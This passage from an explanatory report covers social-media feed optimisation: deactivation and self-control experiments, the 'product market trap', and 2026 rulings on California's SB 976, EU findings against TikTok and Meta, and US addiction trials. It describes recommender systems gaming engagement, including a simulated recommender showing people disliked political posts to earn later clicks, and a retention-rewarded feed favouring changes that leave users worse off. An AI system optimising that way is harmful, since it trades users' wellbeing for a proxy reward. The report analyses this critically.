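The effect of leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations. The effect of leaving Facebook was larger among people over 35. The team had not planned these comparisons in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the overall results.

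Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and those who agreed to leave for $25 a week may differ from other users. Meta employees were among the researchers, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and text. Meta reactivated the accounts automatically after six weeks. The paper's main text gives no figures for later use, so the 2018 experiment is the better guide to what people do once they can return.

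### Where the time goes

People who leave one feed may open another. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly offered a representative sample of users money to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram. An app on participants' phones tracked what they did instead.

| Experiment | Platform | Share of freed time spent offline |
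|---|---|---|
| 2018 deactivation | Facebook | All of it, by people's own account |
| 2020 deactivation | Facebook | About a quarter |
| 2020 deactivation | Instagram | No significant increase |
| Pricing experiment | Facebook | 39% |
| Pricing experiment | Instagram | 29% |

The 2018 figure is the least reliable because people estimated how they spent their time. In 2020, the researchers had phone records for about a quarter of participants. Facebook users spent 37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook but only 9 fewer on apps overall. The pricing experiment paid people to cut back rather than leave, which may partly explain why its results differ.

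In the pricing experiment, only 6% of the time people cut from Facebook went to Instagram or Snapchat. Among apps, games gained the most time from Facebook, while YouTube gained the most from Instagram. Goodman and colleagues had worked for Meta in an antitrust case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission, in which Meta argued that it competed with a wide range of apps and offline activities. Their findings support that argument, although Meta did not fund the paper.

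These substitutions make the small improvements in mood harder to interpret. Someone who replaces Instagram with YouTube is still using a ranked feed. If both feeds made people equally unhappy, switching would not change their mood, and the first feed would wrongly appear harmless in an experiment.

### How much use comes from poor self-control

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment designed to measure how much more people use social media than they would choose to in advance. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 US adults and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers define addiction as habit formation, in which use today increases use later, combined with self-control problems, in which people fail to follow their plans.

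To measure habit formation, the team paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. These participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less, a reduction of 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. This lasting reduction suggests that app use is partly habitual, although participants may instead have learned something from the break.

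To measure self-control problems, the team gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on apps. Limits took effect the next day, and the tool blocked an app once someone reached its limit. The tool was optional, but 89% used it, and average app use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. People were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to do because they could close the app themselves.

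The two problems reinforce each other. Suppose temptation adds 15 minutes a day to someone's planned use, and each extra minute in one three-week period adds 0.3 minutes in the next. If this continues, the total excess approaches

15 × (1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + …) = 15 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 21 minutes a day

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song put their measurements into a more detailed economic model and calculated that people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than twice the reduction from time limits. One reason could be that people set their limits too high, since the researchers also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems.

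Individual results varied widely around the average. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The 31% figure also depends on the model's assumptions and on who volunteered. The experiment took place during the pandemic, before short videos became so widespread. The researchers also guided people through setting limits, so an ordinary settings page would probably have less effect.

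People can overuse apps and still be better off with them than without them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated the loss from self-control problems at $20.3 billion a year across US social media users. Estimates of *consumer surplus*, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year for a single platform. But these surplus estimates usually rely on how much money people would demand to leave while everyone else stays.

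### Staying because everyone else does

A student might keep using Instagram because leaving would mean missing invitations and jokes that everyone else has seen. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that the usual measure of consumer surplus counts avoiding this exclusion as a benefit of the platform, even though the platform's popularity causes the exclusion.

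An invented example shows the difference. Nadia rates her life at 0 if Instagram doesn't exist, −5 if she and her friends all use it, and −30 if her friends use it and she doesn't. In dollars, the two measures are

value if only Nadia would leave: −5 − (−30) = $25

value if the platform would disappear: −5 − 0 = −$5

Nadia would refuse $20 to leave Instagram by herself, so the usual measure records a benefit of $25. She would also pay up to $5 for Instagram to disappear for everyone.

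Bursztyn's team tested for this pattern by asking college students about TikTok and Instagram, with real incentives attached to their answers. Both platforms had positive value on the usual measure but negative value once the researchers included effects on non-users. In the 2023 version of the paper, they reported that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist. They call this a *product market trap*. The trap may be weaker among older people, whose social lives may depend less on one app.

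The deactivation experiments can't detect such a trap, because participants left while most of their friends stayed. Any exclusion they felt would have reduced the benefit of leaving. If everyone left together, nobody would feel excluded in this way, but everyone would lose the platform's useful connections.

### What a retention reward can miss

People may therefore stay on a platform out of habit, because they would lose out by leaving while others stay, or because they haven't found out what life without it is like. They may also stay because they value it. Retention is high in all four cases, so a low departure rate doesn't show that a platform does little harm.

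People can also stay on a platform despite features they dislike. Since 2013, Meta has shown no ads to a randomly chosen group of users. Goodman and colleagues compared them with people who saw the usual number and found that ads reduced use by only 2 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.62 minutes on Instagram. Yet they estimated that users disliked the ads as much as they would a daily charge of $0.70 on Facebook and $0.20 on Instagram. A company looking only at retention might conclude that users barely mind the ads.

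A system rewarded for retention could earn more reward by making people worse off. Suppose Instagram changes its feed so that Nadia's friends talk more about posts they have all seen that day. Keeping up becomes more tiring, and missing a day leaves her further behind.

| | Nadia uses it with her friends | Nadia leaves alone | Cost of leaving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | −5 | −30 | 25 |
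| After the change | −10 | −40 | 30 |

Nadia is worse off whether she stays or leaves, but she now loses more by leaving, so she is more likely to stay. A retention reward would favour the change. A longer horizon wouldn't correct this, because the reward would then also include her extra visits in later months.

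## Court cases and rules on addictive feeds and notifications

Individual users can do little about a feed that makes it harder to leave. Legislators, regulators and courts have begun to limit feeds and notifications, mainly to protect minors. By early December 2026, few disputes had reached a final decision.

### California limits the data a feed can use

California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, became law in September 2024. It prohibits platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's verified consent. According to *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026), the Act counts a feed as addictive if it recommends, selects or prioritises users' posts using information that the user provided or that is otherwise associated with the user or their device. The definition doesn't mention clicks or time spent, and it has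 exceptions for searches, private messages and authors the user has expressly asked to see.

Under these rules, X could show the cyclist's video from the first section to a 15-year-old who follows the cyclist or searches for mountain biking. It couldn't add the video to the teenager's feed on the basis of similar videos they had watched. A model that estimates P(like | user's history, post) would have to estimate P(like | post) instead, which is the same for everyone. An RL system would also lose most of the user information in its state.

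SB 976 doesn't restrict what a platform optimizes its feed for. A platform could apparently still rank posts by how many clicks they get from the public, or train a system to find the posts that keep an average teenager visiting for a year.

Platforms must also let parents limit a child's time on a personalised feed, with a default of one hour a day. For a system that plans ahead and is rewarded for total time, this could make encouraging daily visits more effective than encouraging longer ones. Once a teenager has used up the hour, a more absorbing feed adds no time that day, but an extra visit the next day could add up to 60 minutes.

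For now, the law covers only users whom a platform knows to be minors. From 1 January 2027, platforms must apply the restrictions to everyone they haven't reasonably determined to be an adult, as Nelson (2025) explains in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court opinion from the Ninth Circuit. The state published draft rules on age checks in May 2026 and then began reviewing public comments, according to the California Attorney General's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)*.

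### The blocked limits on notifications

SB 976 also prohibits notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's consent, according to the California Attorney General's summary. Inside Privacy's *California Passes Law to Protect Minors from Addictive Feeds* describes a similar limit during school hours. Neither limit is in force, because Davila blocked both at the end of 2024 and California didn't appeal. The Ninth Circuit later blocked a ban on showing minors how many likes a post has, but upheld a rule that makes minors' accounts private by default.

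The night-time limit would make a notification system hold notifications at 2 a.m., but it would not change the system's objective. A myopic system might send its whole queue at 6 a.m., while a system like LinkedIn's, which has learned the effect of several unseen notifications, might spread them out. The limit would not require either system to send fewer notifications in total.

### Is a personalised feed speech?

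In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated platforms' content moderation as expression protected by the First Amendment, but did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also protected. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, then challenged SB 976's feed rules and failed, partly because the courts needed to know how each company's feed worked. Meta, TikTok and Google sued separately.

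The companies argued that their feeds convey a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. They pointed out that employees choose what the algorithms optimise for, and said that personalisation can't be separated from moderation.

Meta's scoring, like X's, combines predicted reactions into a single number. On 5 August 2026, Davila refused to block the feed rules, reasoning that the companies decide to show whatever will interest the user but leave the algorithm to determine what that is. He called the result "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform doesn't show someone cat videos because its leaders think cats are good, whereas a ban on hate speech expresses a judgement that hate speech is bad.

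The mirror comparison fits a click predictor better than a system that plans ahead. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender showed people political posts they disliked in order to get more clicks later, so its choices did not reflect their interests. But this doesn't make such a feed speech, because a system that picks posts for their effect on someone's future clicks still isn't choosing them for their message. The absence of that kind of choice was Davila's main reason for denying protection.

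Calvert (2026) objects in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* that the ruling harms the platforms' free-speech rights and makes it harder for minors to find lawful content efficiently. The companies made the second argument too. YouTube hosts 20 billion videos, so a search box is a poor substitute for recommendations. Davila answered that minors can still search for whatever they want. But people can only search for things they have thought of.

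Removing personalisation can also make a feed worse in some ways. For example, Facebook's chronological feed showed people a larger share of content from untrustworthy sources.

On 21 August, Davila declined to suspend the feed rules while the companies appealed, saying they hadn't shown irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). The companies made the same request to the Ninth Circuit in September (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026), and California filed its opposing arguments in October (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026). Davila's ruling is preliminary, and he noted that further evidence could show the rules are unconstitutional.

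### The European Commission challenges the objective

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the act, issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta for addictive design.

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published in February, the European Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. Some companies train their systems to make people open an app more often. Kuaishou's return-time policy, for example, earns more reward when people reopen the app sooner, and a regulator could see those quick returns as a sign of compulsive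 use.

In July, the Commission reached similar conclusions about Facebook and Instagram. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), it calls on Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Both announcements list push notifications among the addictive features, but neither includes them in its examples of what to change, so it is unclear whether the Commission wants fewer notifications, different hours or a different way of choosing them.

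The announcement doesn't define "less engagement-oriented", which refers to the system's objective. If Meta replaced predicted clicks with predicted survey ratings, as Facebook did in its year-long notification experiment, the new system would probably qualify. A system that instead predicted whether someone would return next month would still be optimized for engagement, but over a longer period.

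A second finding against TikTok, on 6 November, concerned "rabbit holes" in its For You feed. Officials described it as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). The Commission is concerned that the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Click predictors also tend to strengthen existing tastes, so a feed can do this without long-horizon optimization.

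Loupia (2026) reports in *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* that pressing "not interested" on a weight-loss video may not stop similar ones from appearing. A scoring formula with X's weights could produce this result. If a weight-loss video scores 0.30 and pressing the button raises the predicted chance of another "not interested" by 0.3 percentage points, X's August weight of −43.2 lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.17, which may still be higher than the alternatives.

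The companies can reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), and 6% of that would be about $11 billion. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" and promised to fight them. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the case against Meta has a contestable legal basis and is easier to understand as a strategic and symbolic move.

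### Addiction trials in the United States

In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. On 9 June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026).

A damages verdict doesn't specify how a company must rank posts. The company could change the reward its ranking system optimizes, remove a feature such as autoplay, or pay the damages and change nothing. A finding about a service's overall design also doesn't show how much of the harm came from ranking, notifications or endless scrolling.

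Thousands of similar lawsuits are moving forward in federal court. The companies argued that they were immune under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. On 10 August, the Ninth Circuit rejected their appeal, CBS News reports in *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court said it had no jurisdiction at this stage because Section 230 can be a defence against liability but doesn't prevent a lawsuit. The companies can therefore still rely on it later.

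Twenty-nine state attorneys general took Meta to trial in California the same month. They allege that Meta knowingly designed addictive systems that put users at risk. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*, cites projections that the claims could exceed $1 trillion.

Internal documents matter in these disputes because they can show what a company knew. EPIC (2026), a campaign group that supported California in the SB 976 case, says leaks and whistleblowers revealed that companies knew engagement-maximising features were profitable but bad for users. Massachusetts cited Meta's own research on notifications in its case against the company. Such documents are better evidence of what a company knew than of whether a feature caused harm, because measuring the harm requires a comparison with people who don't have the feature, as in the experiments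 with silenced notifications.

Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) that the plaintiffs' lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as design defects, which effectively guts Section 230. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues that if courts treat part of a service as the platform's own contribution, and so give it less protection under Section 230, they should protect it under the First Amendment as the platform's own expression.

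Davila's ruling suggests that a feed could get neither protection. The two positions are compatible, because a company can be responsible for a feature that expresses nothing, as a carmaker is responsible for its brakes. But it is hard to decide whether a feed expresses something, because the same score can combine a prediction of what someone will click with a penalty for posts the company dislikes.

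### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Psychologists disagree about whether anyone can be addicted to social media. Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University quoted by Techdirt, describes both sides. Some researchers point to people who lose control of their use, have symptoms resembling withdrawal and keep using social media despite the harm. Others reply that the studies rely on self-reports, that researchers haven't replicated the findings, and that many heavy users have no clinical impairment unless they already had problems.

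Nesi thinks the word "addiction" may be right for a small number of people who can't stop even though their use seriously impairs their lives, but wrong for the vast majority, including most children. She argues that keeping the word for severe cases strengthens the argument for holding companies responsible, and that applying it to ordinary use shifts attention from the platforms' design to diagnosing individuals. Masnick goes further, arguing that social media doesn't appear to be inherently harmful to children and that broad restrictions hurt the many people it helps.

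Part of the disagreement is about what "addiction" means. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's broader definition, based on habits and self-control, can include someone who scrolls for 20 minutes longer than planned and is otherwise fine. SB 976 instead calls a feed "addictive" if it uses personal data, even if nobody overuses it. The Ninth Circuit rejected NetChoice's argument that the law's term was pejorative and too vague.

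A jury can reasonably find that a service seriously harmed one person even if most users are unaffected. But a rule for all minors also restricts those who use their feeds without difficulty, so justifying it requires evidence that the benefits to some outweigh the losses to others. The large deactivation experiments can't show whether this is true, because their participants were adults who left a platform entirely, not teenagers who kept using it without personalised ranking.

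### What the rules would change in a ranking system

| Measure | Data | Objective | Horizon | Notifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 976, feed rules | No personal data without parental consent | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| SB 976, notification rules (blocked) | No limit | No limit | No limit | None at night or in school hours without consent |
| EU findings on TikTok, February | Not specified | "Adapting" the recommender | Not specified | Criticised, but no change specified |
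| EU findings on Meta, July | Not specified | Less engagement-oriented | Not specified | Criticised, but no change specified |
| California verdict, March | No instruction | No instruction | No instruction | No instruction |

None of these measures distinguishes click prediction from long-horizon optimisation. The difference came up in the SB 976 case, where a YouTube executive described the company's recommender as "optimized for long-term user satisfaction". Davila treated that aim the same as maximising engagement, since in both cases the system uses personal data to predict what a user will want.

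A rule based only on the horizon would also be hard to justify. Looking a year ahead could lead one company to send fewer notifications, as Facebook's experiment suggests, and another to build habits that users later regret. To tell these cases apart, a regulator would need to know what the system's reward measures and what happens to its users.
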